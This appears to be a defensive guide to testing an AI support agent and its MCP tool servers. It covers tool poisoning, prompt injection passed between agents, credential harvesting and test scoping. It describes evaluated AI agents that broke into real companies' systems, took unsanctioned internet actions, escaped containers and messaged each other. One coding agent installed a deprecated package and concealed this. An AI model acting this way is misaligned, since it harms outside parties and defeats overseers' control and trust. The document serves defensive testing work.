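| Cursor | Several, by default | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
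| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. The three applications that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well, each with one "partial" result and no "unsafe" ones. Cursor did much worse, but it ran a different set of models, so its results could be due to the application, the models or both.

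Some of the grades also need careful interpretation. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal and could not create the link. In the script test, Cursor and Cline ran the script after someone explicitly told them to, which is weaker evidence than an agent acting on a definition alone.

The comparison does show that five of the seven applications accepted definitions without scanning them, and the other two scanned them only partly. Many of the "safe" results came from the model's refusal rather than from checks in the application, and that refusal could disappear with a change of model. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which analyzes how these applications work, similarly finds that they turn the model's output into tool calls without verifying it, which gives a malicious server room to manipulate the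 model.

The approval screens in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. Before the shop relies on staff approval, the tester should send a harmless call with a long value ending in a fixed phrase. If staff can approve the call without seeing the phrase, they could also approve a call with stolen data hidden in the same place.

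### How common poisoned tools are

The benchmarks start with a poisoned tool already connected. To find out how often that might happen, Kraishan took a snapshot of the official public MCP registry in August 2026, which listed 21,643 servers. A program searched the available source code for eight kinds of weakness. It found no poisoned definitions in the 14,353 servers scanned, which puts a statistical upper limit of 0.027% on their prevalence.

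That limit is probably too low. The program recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and applying the same formula to that number gives a limit of about 0.09%. The program also looked for wording like that of published demonstrations, so it could have missed subtler instructions. Kraishan checked samples of the other findings by hand, but they included no poisoned definitions, so there was no way to measure how many the program missed.

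An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. The two studies examined different servers, and their detectors may account for much of the difference. In Kraishan's hand-checked sample, only 56% of alarms were genuine, and only 17% were for one class of weakness. A study that counts raw alarms could easily report several times the true number of cases.

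Ox Security started instead with suspicious software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including npm packages, MCP servers and agent skills. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged, and code that ran on installation or import appeared in 16%. Among agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

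The 22% is a share of flagged servers, so it doesn't conflict with Kraishan's result of zero and can't show how common poisoning is among all servers. It suggests that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss part of the problem. Ox sells software security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that older checks are inadequate, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

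#### Changes that users don't see

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. In 51.1% of them, the description, packages or network addresses listed in the registry changed. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the content or destination behind them changed. For most of these servers, the silent change was simply a rewritten description.

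More important for the shop, Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most were probably routine migrations. But the protocol would not notify a user who had already installed the server, and neither the registry nor the user's software could distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a tester who watches it for changes will miss a rewritten definition, even one that adds an instruction for the model. The tester has to collect definitions from the server itself.

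Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a yearly review would be far too slow. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Kraishan suggests that poor maintenance may cause both the silent changes and the weaknesses. If so, frequent silent changes would be a reason to review a server sooner, but not evidence of an attack.

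### Old servers that coding agents install

A tool can be dangerous even if no one has poisoned it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* covers research by the security company Glow, which reviewed transcripts of real coding agent sessions. When developers asked for a connection to a service such as GitHub, some agents installed an old reference server that its maintainers had archived, even though GitHub maintains its own server.

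Glow studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. These figures indicate the likely cause but don't measure how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) gives a similar explanation. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and forum posts behind it, while its replacement has a few months of documentation.

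Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst was in a server for controlling a web browser, where a prompt injection could lead the agent to run any command on the developer's machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Developers have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, although Glow knew of no attack that used the flaws.

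Looking up a package before installing it did not always help. In one session, the agent read a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

The shop's support agent can't install packages, but the developers who maintain it may use a coding agent that can. If a developer asks for a parcel-tracking connection, the coding agent may choose a server nobody at the shop has heard of. The tester should compare the servers in the coding agent's configuration with the approved list and check whether each server still has a maintainer. Glow also recommends approving only one server for each service.

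### Why comparing versions is not enough

The usual defence against malicious updates is pinning. The shop records the exact version it has approved, with a fingerprint of the package's contents, and installs nothing else until someone has reviewed the changes. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have had their emails stolen, and anyone comparing it with 1.0.16 would have had to read only one changed line.

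Pinning depends on the first version being clean. Ox reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare against. It is unclear from Infosecurity Magazine's article what the 82% is a share of, though the preceding figures concern MCP servers. The first version Ox observed may not have been the first published. The survey began in July, so a server that turned malicious in May could count as malicious from the start.

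Even if the true share is much smaller, a check that looks only for changes would approve those servers and keep them unchanged. The old browser server would also pass, because an archived package no longer changes. Kraishan recommends a form of pinning that trusts whatever the client sees on first use and warns of any later difference. This is a sensible way to detect a redirected address, but it would also miss any problem already present at first use.

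For a hosted server, the shop can't pin the code. Ox found that 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where outsiders could not verify the deployed code. The operator could change what happens to customers' addresses without altering the definitions, the server's address or the format of the results.

Reviewers therefore have to catch, before adoption, most of the problems that people often rely on version checks to catch. A hosted server runs code that the organization can't inspect, so the organization also has to limit the harm that code could do.

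### An acceptance test for the shipping server

The shop's shipping company hosts the server itself, but some companies offer a package for customers to install. The tester can examine much more of a package:

| Check | Package on the shop's machine | Server hosted by the shipping company |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Match the package, its repository and its owner to the company | Match the server's address to the company |
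| Full definition | Capture the text the model receives | The same |
| Behaviour in isolation | Watch files, programs and results during each call | Watch results and changes to a test account |
| Destinations contacted | Record every outgoing connection | Record only the connection to the company |
| Changes | Compare the package, definitions and behaviour | Compare the address, definitions and behaviour |

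*Publisher.* The tester should get the server's name and address from the shipping company's own website or account manager, not from a registry search or a coding agent. The false postmark-mcp package had a plausible name and a real developer, but it did not come from Postmark's owner. The server fails this check if the company no longer maintains it or can't confirm that it is theirs. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so this check will sometimes rule out a harmless server.

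The tester connects the server to a copy of the agent that has no access to real data, then saves the full tool definitions from the context log. The saved text should include parameter names, examples and result formats, because MITRE notes that an attacker can put instructions in any of them. The tester should view the raw text, which can reveal characters that the settings page hides.

A parcel lookup needs a parcel number and perhaps a postcode. The tester should hold the server for review if the tool's definition includes a parameter for the customer's message, a reference to the email tool, a claim to priority over other tools or an instruction to keep something from the user. An odd parameter may be innocent, but the company should be able to explain it.

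Reading the text can still miss a subtle instruction, so the tester also runs ordinary tickets with and without the shipping definitions loaded. Most of the tickets should have nothing to do with delivery. If the agent starts opening other customers' tickets or sending different emails when the definitions are present, the tester can remove them one at a time to find the cause. Each ticket needs several runs, because a model's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed.

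*Behaviour in isolation.* The tester calls each tool directly, without a model, using a test account and invented parcels. The results should match what the company's website shows for them. A lookup must not change the delivery address, and a change of address must affect only the parcel in the request. If the tool is an installed package, the test machine should contain no real credentials, and the tester can put a dummy file where they would normally be and see whether the server opens it.

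*Destinations contacted.* The tester records all of a package's network traffic from installation onwards, including the contents of outgoing messages where possible. A list of destinations alone would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the extra recipient was in a normal request to the email service. The package fails if it contacts a host that the company can't explain, or sends data that the task doesn't need.

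With a hosted server, the tester can see the data that leaves the shop but not where the company sends it next. The tester can partly check this by giving each test parcel an email address that appears nowhere else. If unrelated mail arrives there, the address has leaked or the company has shared it. If nothing arrives, someone may still have copied the address without using it.

The better protection is for the shop to put its own small program, with tool definitions the shop has written, between the agent and the server. The program would send the server only the parcel number and postcode, and return only a status code and a date to the agent. The model would then never read the company's definitions or any free text in its results, including instructions in couriers' notes. The company could still return a false status or misuse the data it receives, so staff should have to approve changes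 to a delivery address.

The agent's software should compare the tool definitions with the approved copy each time it loads them. If they differ, it should disconnect the server before the new text enters the context, because a warning afterwards would come too late for that session. A new package version or a different host should also trigger a review. Many of these changes will be harmless, so the comparison should show the reviewer which words or settings differ.

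The shop should also repeat its calls with the test parcels on a schedule, since an operator can change the code without changing the definitions. A server could detect the test account and behave normally for it, so some calls should use an account that looks like any other customer's. While the server is disconnected, staff can look up parcels on the shipping company's website and the agent can keep answering other questions.

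## Testing tool servers as network services

The acceptance test for the shipping server covers what a tool could do to the agent. Many tool servers are also ordinary network services, and an attacker who can connect to one directly may not need the agent. Suppose the furniture shop runs its ticket, web and email tools as MCP servers on its own machines. If the ticket server lets a stranger connect and read customers' tickets, the stranger could do so even if the model resists every planted instruction.

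### Calling a server without the agent

The simplest weakness is missing authentication, which means the server responds to anyone who can reach it. Its responses include a list of its tools, and Akamai points out that this list can give an attacker an overview of the business behind them.

Developers may expose a server without meaning to. *Breaking the Control Plane*, a TROOPERS talk abstract, warns that they often treat MCP servers as developer tools and let them accept connections on every network interface. Even a program on a developer's own machine may be reachable through the browser. Anthropic's debugging tool, MCP Inspector, could run shell commands and required no login. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to send commands to it. Anthropic fixed this by adding a session token and checking where requests came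 from.

A token, the string a program presents to prove what it may do, can grant too much access. Anyone who obtains the token for the shop's service account, for example, can read every ticket. A server may also check that a caller can use the parcel lookup without checking whether the caller may see that particular parcel.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. The shop's web tool runs inside the shop's network, so a request for an internal address might return a page meant only for staff. If the tool runs on a rented cloud machine, the request might reach the metadata service, which can supply the machine's credentials. An attacker could send the request directly to an open tool server, or put the address in a ticket and rely on the agent to pass the address to the tool.

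Requiring a login doesn't fix flaws in the server's code. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* examined about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in those for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The Doris server verified users' tokens and had modules for validating queries, but still allowed SQL injection, in which a caller's input changes the meaning of a database query.

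For local servers, the tester should also find out who can change the command that starts them. An outsider who can set this command through a form could take control of the machine. OX Security found an application that let users supply the command and ran it even when no MCP server started. OX blamed Anthropic's original MCP code. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports Anthropic's reply that the user must explicitly approve the change and that developers are responsible for securing their code.

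### What a scan of public servers found

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned public MCP servers in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026. A program collected addresses from eleven sources:

- public logs of website certificates (crt.sh)
- GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and applications
- the package registries npm and PyPI
- the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com
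- Censys, FOFA and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected machines

The program sent each address an opening MCP message and confirmed 640 different servers from the replies. A second program with 34 test modules audited 414 of them, but Padilla did not run the denial-of-service tests. After checking the strongest findings by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, 19 of them now public, to the servers' maintainers.

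One of these was in a document-processing server that would fetch any address. When Padilla gave it the address of a cloud metadata service, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with a baseline of 0.3. Padilla treats the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the service. But a blocked connection can also be slow, because the server waits for a reply that never comes, so the delay is better evidence that the server tried to connect than that it succeeded.

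The paper's best-known figure is that 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of issuing tokens with limited permissions. Some of these servers used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all of them were open to anyone, although Padilla's discussion calls them "unauthenticated". The table lists this figure with others that are easy to confuse with it.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
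|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 380 of 414 (91.8%) | Audited servers without OAuth |
| Padilla | 106 of 464 (23%) | Servers in the third run with tools that anyone could call without a credential |
| Padilla | 687 | Tools, not servers, that appeared to run shell commands without authentication |
| Sohail | 63 of 76 (83%) | Reachable servers from two registries that required authentication |

Padilla's audit was less likely to include well-protected servers, because the first program excluded servers that returned an authentication error and Padilla never tried to get past a login. The share of all public servers without OAuth is therefore probably lower than 91.8%.

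Sohail's sample is skewed the other way, toward servers that require authentication, because most of its reachable servers ran on Smithery's hosting platform, which puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. On Smithery, 53 of 56 required authentication, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, so they are also older. Neither study gives a reliable authentication rate for all MCP servers. Open servers are not rare, though, since an earlier scan reported in Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* found 1,862 with no authentication.

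The 687 shell tools probably belong to far fewer servers. Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and there were at most 41 of them in any run. The automated counts for other weaknesses, such as 29 servers flagged for SSRF, have no measured error rate.

Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers in the third run were gone three days later, and takes this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review. Some may have been restarting or running on a laptop that someone had closed. The scan is good evidence that serious flaws exist on live servers, but it left out servers on private networks and users' machines, where most of the shop's servers are.

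### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

A new version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026, four days after Padilla's last run. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) explains that the revision removed the opening handshake and the session ID that could link a client's later requests to that handshake. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it. A scanner that looks for the old handshake, as Padilla's did, would miss servers that support only the new version.

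These changes give the people who build and run servers several duties:

| Change | What the server's operator has to do |
|---|---|
| No handshake or session ID | Check the caller's identity and permissions on every request |
| State handles, which are strings that carry a task from one call to the next | Check that the handle belongs to the caller |
| OAuth built into the protocol's authorisation | Accept only tokens issued for this server |
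| Long-running tasks | Tie each task to the identity that started it |
| MCP Apps, which display a server's interactive pages inside the AI application | Prevent stored text from running as code on those pages |

In *The New MCP Specification*, written before the final release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri expected the revision to eliminate session hijacking (an attacker taking over someone else's session) at the protocol level. They also warned that developers would now have to build the security boundaries themselves.

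Kale is particularly concerned about state handles. A handle is text in the conversation, so a planted instruction might expose one or insert another. Kale describes the result as a valid credential, but a stolen handle works only if the server accepts it without checking who sent it.

At the shop, even that check might not be enough. The agent uses the same account for every customer, so the shipping server can't tell one customer's session from another's. The shop's own program in front of the shipping server could store each handle with its ticket and keep the handle out of the model's context.

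Published accounts disagree about whether MCP requires OAuth. Sohail writes that the June 2025 version made it mandatory for hosted servers, while Padilla describes it as optional. A tester has to check what the server does either way. Some older features remain available during a 12-month deprecation period, so a server that accepts both old and new versions of the protocol needs testing with each, because a login check that works in one could be missing from the other.

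### Instructions passed from one agent to another

Suppose the shop adds a refund agent that takes requests from the support agent. An instruction planted by a customer could then reach the refund agent in a message from the shop's own system, and the refund agent might treat that message less cautiously than a stranger's ticket.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, calls attacks of this kind "protocol pivoting" when they cross from one communication protocol to another. He gives an example in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A planted instruction makes an agent call an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.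 The second agent accepts the task because of who sent it, and deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Press reports in October described Mohiuddin's findings at several organisations, including Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 and the French government. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) explains that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be working as its builders intended.

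*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) describes two flaws. Google's MCP Toolbox could follow a redirect to an internal address (CVE-2026-14540). Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0, which restricts the addresses the server may contact. Rapid7's Bulk Export server let a caller insert data into a query (CVE-2026-97228, severity 2.7), and Rapid7 fixed the flaw in September.

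Both are familiar flaws in individual servers. An attacker could use either as a step in a longer attack, but neither is evidence that an instruction passed through several agents at a real company. As of the June draft, Syed had tested his scanner only on purpose-built servers and had left movement between protocols for further analysis.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec argues that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. His description fits how the attack begins and spreads, because each agent follows text an outsider wrote. Mohiuddin's term is still useful for the point where one system passes a request to another and information about the request's origin is lost. Chang and colleagues' experiment with several agents gives better evidence that this matters.

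The dispute makes little difference to the test. The tester still checks whether each agent follows a marker, then whether the refund agent verifies the request independently. The refund agent should look up the order and amount in the shop's records and require the same approval whether a person or an agent sends the request.

### Credentials that widen a foothold

A planted instruction usually affects an agent only while it remains in the context or memory. If the instruction gets the agent to reveal a password or key, the attacker can return from another computer and bypass the agent's controls. MITRE has separate techniques for three places where an agent might find credentials:

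| Where the credential is | ATLAS technique | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083) | The key for the shipping server |
| Documents in the index | RAG Credential Harvesting (T0082) | A password that an employee pasted into a ticket before resolving it |
| Data available through tools | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (T0098) | A supplier's login details in a live ticket |

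Indexing can make an old mistake much worse. Few people would reopen that resolved ticket, but the pipeline might retrieve it for anyone who asks a related question.

Long-lived keys are especially useful to an attacker because they work until someone replaces them. *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,200 open-source MCP servers, 53% of which relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Of those keys, 79% passed through environment variables, which are settings that a program and any process it starts can usually read. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands may therefore also expose the keys.

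A hosting platform can expose many customers' keys at once. Glasp describes an October 2025 flaw in Smithery's deployment platform that made credentials for more than 3,000 applications readable. The same platform gave Sohail's sample its high authentication rate, but it was also a shared point of failure.

To test for exposed credentials, the tester can put a different dummy key in each of the three places. The keys should grant no access but trigger an alert if anyone tries them on a test login page. The tester then asks related questions from a customer account and checks the context log. If a key reaches the context, the system fails the test even if the agent refuses to reveal the key, because a different request might get the agent to reveal it.

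The shop can keep its own keys out of the model's context by having the surrounding program add them after the model writes a tool call. It should also search the index for real credentials. If it finds any, it should replace them as well as delete the text, because someone may already have copied them.

### Checks for the support agent

The shop can run these checks on its own servers, but needs the shipping company's permission to test the shipping server. Each check needs a valid request as a control, since a server that is down will appear to reject every request.

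| Check | What the tester does | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Tries to connect from the internet, an office computer and a test page in a developer's browser | A server answers from somewhere it shouldn't |
| Authentication | Requests the tool list and calls a harmless tool with no token, an invented token and an expired one | The server accepts any of them |
| Token scope | Uses a read-only token to change a test record, a token for one server on another, and account A's token to read account B's ticket | Any of these requests succeeds |
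| Outbound addresses | Asks the web tool to fetch an internal test server, directly and through a redirect from a permitted test page | The test server records a request |
| Hand-over logs | Sends a marked request from the support agent to a tool or another agent | The two logs don't agree, or the tester can't match them |

The reachability check should include office computers because an attacker may already control one. If only the agent's machine needs to reach the ticket server, the shop can block connections from everywhere else. The server should still require a token, because a firewall rule can change.

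The shop should issue separate tokens for reading tickets, sending email and changing deliveries. If one token covered all three, an attacker who stole it from the ticket server could send email from the shop's address. To mimic the agent, the tester should also use the agent's service account to try to read account B's ticket while handling account A's. The server can refuse only if the request includes the customer's identity, supplied by the surrounding program rather than the model.

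For outbound requests, an internal test server gives clearer evidence than Padilla's timing method because its log shows whether a connection arrived. Syed recommends checking the IP address when the tool server connects, since a website's name can point to a different machine by then. The tool server should repeat the check after every redirect. Syed also recommends separate limits in the operating system or container, which would still apply if the tool server's own check failed. The tester can confirm that those limits work by turning off the check on a test copy of the tool server.

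The hand-over logs should record the original ticket number, the account that made the request, the exact arguments and the result. Without a protocol session ID, the shop needs to attach its own identifier to each request. The surrounding program should create it, because a planted instruction could make the model copy an identifier from another ticket. If the support agent's log shows a £20 refund request and the refund agent's log shows £200, the shared identifier lets the tester find where the amount changed.

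## Writing the scope and keeping the test inside it

The map of the support agent shows the furniture shop what it could test. A scope document sets out where each simulated attack starts, how far it may go and who can stop it. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's consent, call this agreement the rules of engagement. Agents make the scope document harder to write because they choose their own steps and may extend a test to systems that nobody anticipated.

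### Choosing where each attack starts

Each test case should start from one attacker position. Otherwise the tester might combine a customer's ticket with an employee's knowledge of the index and report a risk that no real customer poses.

| Attacker position | What the attack may use | Paths this opens | What the attack may not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | An email address and a test website | Live tickets, web pages | A customer account |
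| Customer | Accounts A and B, each with an invented order | Live and resolved tickets, memory, delivery notes on returned parcels | Anything only staff can see |
| Employee who can edit documents | A staff login for help articles | Help articles in the index | Administrator rights |
| Tool publisher | A small MCP server that the tester built | Tool definitions, code and results | The shipping company's real server |
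| Network client | An office computer and test tokens | The shop's own tool servers | The token for the agent's service account |

The last column limits only the attack, so the tester can and should still read the context log and search the index in every test. But a tester who studies the stored chunks and then words a customer's ticket to match them is testing the customer position with knowledge it shouldn't have. If the shop can spare two people, one can write the tickets while the other reads the logs.

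A position can also change partway through a test. Suppose a ticket from account A gets the agent to reveal a key. If the key is one of the tester's dummies, the tester can try it on the test login page. If it is real, the tester should report it without using it, because the shop's consent may not cover the system the key opens.

### Goals and forbidden effects

A test's goal should be a harmless event that testers can confirm in a log. "Steal customer data" is too vague, and achieving it would do damage. A better goal is "the fixed phrase from account B's ticket appears in the answer to account A", which tests the same weakness with invented data.

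Forbidden effects are outcomes that the test must prevent even though a real attacker might cause them. The agent must not send a message to anyone outside the test, open a real customer's ticket or change a real delivery.

The test also must not pass planted text to a real customer. If the tester plants a ticket about table legs in the live index, the pipeline may retrieve it for any customer who asks about table legs, and some could receive an answer that ends in an unexplained sum. The tester should therefore plant instructions only in a copy of the index. To check whether the live index takes in tickets, the tester only needs to submit a ticket about a product the shop doesn't sell, containing a random string and no instruction.

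### Testing the whole chain or starting in the context

A whole-chain test of the index starts with a customer's ticket and ends at the recorder behind the email tool. The tester can instead put the ticket's text directly into the agent's context and see what the agent does. Penetration testers take a similar shortcut, called "assumed breach", when they start inside a network rather than breaking into it.

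| | Whole chain | Starting in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A rebuild of the index for each new wording | Minutes |
| Work for others | Staff resolve the test tickets | None |
| Clean-up | Ticket, index, caches and memory | The test session, plus any memory it wrote |
| What a success proves | An attacker in that position can reach the goal | The model follows this text and the software permits the action |
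| What stays unproven | How often a better-written text would get through | Whether an attacker could get the text into the context |

The less often the pipeline retrieves the marker, the more queries the tester saves by placing it directly in the context. At the invented retrieval rate of 40%, the tester needs about 250 queries through the pipeline to get 100 sessions with the marker in context, but only 100 if the marker is placed there directly. If the ticket never entered the index, all 250 pipeline queries are wasted.

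However, a test that skips retrieval can give a misleading rate if its text differs from what the pipeline would deliver, as Chang and colleagues' results showed. The tester can reduce this problem by running the whole chain a few times and saving exactly what reaches the model, including the chunk's boundaries, its source label and the other results around it. Later tests can reuse that copy until the shop changes its chunk size, reranker or prompt.

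The choice also depends on what the shop has to decide. If it is comparing two models, it can start both from the same saved context. But to decide whether to stop indexing resolved tickets, it needs to know whether a customer's text gets through the whole pipeline.

### Guidance, vendors' terms and valid findings

MITRE has begun to turn its catalogue of attacks into tests that others can run. The tests use threat emulation, which copies an attacker's known behaviour to see whether defences detect or stop it. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners have produced guidance, best practices and a structure for playbooks. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with scripts that let a tester change the model. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its platform for automated attack emulation.

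A scripted playbook would help the shop repeat a test after it changes models. But the shop still needs its own scope, because a chatbot scenario doesn't specify which customer accounts a tester may use or how to remove a ticket from an index.

During tests, AI agents run in isolated environments called sandboxes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, recommends in its guidelines that each sandbox fit the design of the evaluation, according to its *Incident Report*. One practical way to do this is to specify the environment in a file that a computer can use to build it. Inspect Cyber, a toolkit for cybersecurity tests, uses one file to describe the evaluation and another to list the sandbox's services and the network links between them, according to its *Evaluation Configuration*. With a file like the second, the shop and an outside tester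 could agree on the network before the test, though they would still have to check that the running system matches it.

#### What counts as a finding

A tester who wants to examine a vendor's product needs the vendor's permission as well as the shop's. The vendor may already give it through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of security flaws and sets terms for finding them. The scope should quote the terms in force on the day of the test, including any limits on accounts, automated requests and access to other people's data. If those terms don't cover the planned test, the tester needs the vendor's written permission.

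The terms also determine which reports the vendor accepts, and a vendor can reject a report about a real flaw. For example, Glow's report on flaws in the archived MCP reference servers was closed as out of scope, according to Help Net Security, though the maintainers offered to consider marking the npm package as deprecated. Companies that still run one of those servers remain at risk.

People can also disagree about who is responsible for a weakness, as OX Security and Anthropic did over the command that starts a local MCP server. Prompt injection can lead to similar disputes because a vendor could treat a strange answer as a limitation of the model and accept only reports in which the agent crosses a permission boundary.

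The shop can avoid this argument in its own test by defining three levels of finding in advance:

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text followed | The answer contains something the agent could produce only by following the marker | The correct sum appears |
| Boundary crossed | A log shows the agent using data or a tool outside the customer's task | The agent opens account B's ticket for account A |
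| Effect completed | A stand-in records the result | The email recorder receives the fixed phrase |

All three are worth reporting, but they need different responses. The first may mean only that a customer can make the agent add a number to that customer's own answer. The second shows that the agent can reach data it doesn't need, which the shop can fix without changing the model's behaviour. An outside vendor may accept only the last two, so the tester should keep the evidence for each level separate.

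### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and testing organisations disclosed that agents under test had acted against real companies and people. Most of these tests measured how well agents could attack computer systems, and some ran with the models' usual misuse filters turned off. These tests were much more dangerous than putting markers in support tickets, but the mistakes behind the incidents were often ordinary ones that a furniture shop could also make.

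#### Internet access that nobody intended

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests run with Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, and the prompt stated that they had none, but they were connected because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations and mostly took them to be part of the exercise.

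The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. The incidents involved six of those runs. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity themselves.

In one incident, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that Irregular's staff normally check such names but missed this little-known domain. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement about another Irregular test in which the target's name matched a real domain and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

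Meta and Google had similar failures. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems after gaining internet access, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Gemini entered three companies' systems during a May test that was also supposed to be offline.

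The changes announced afterwards vary in detail. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and promised wider monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on vendors. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck the environment before every run, because someone could register a matching domain after the test was designed. Google said its testing partner had changed its processes, but the statement in Eastern Eye contains no details. Meta told Gold it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

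In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised Irregular's account for giving no dates for its fixes, naming nobody responsible for them and offering outsiders no way to verify them. He also pointed out that rechecking names would help directly only if the real domain had become relevant after the test was designed. His objections suggest that the shop's scope should give each containment measure an owner and a check that someone else can repeat.

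The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In Anthropic's account, Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases and that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini had entered the companies' systems before it stopped. A model that stops itself may limit the damage, but the test still needs a closed network.

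Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the systems in scope would probably have prevented the access. That remedy doesn't suit the shop's test, because the support agent has to run with its normal prompt. A warning about tests and boundaries could change how the agent responds to a planted instruction, so the shop has to enforce the boundary outside the model.

#### Internet access with too few limits

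AISI chose to give its agents internet access so they could download tools. It ran them in a virtual machine to keep them away from its other systems, and that boundary held. But AISI had not set a technical limit on what the agents could do to anyone else.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says some attempts failed only because people were careful.

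A general security monitor detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. Some of that material had already affected the test, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions left by an earlier one.

AISI now requires a reason for any internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It will also check that each task can be solved within the rules. In some of the 122 runs, a mistake in the prompt had misled the agent into treating actions outside the intended scope as the only way to succeed. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct.

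#### A shared service with a way out

OpenAI's tests ran in isolated containers without direct internet access. Agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI explains in its August technical report that agents exploited this service to get out and also used it to leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

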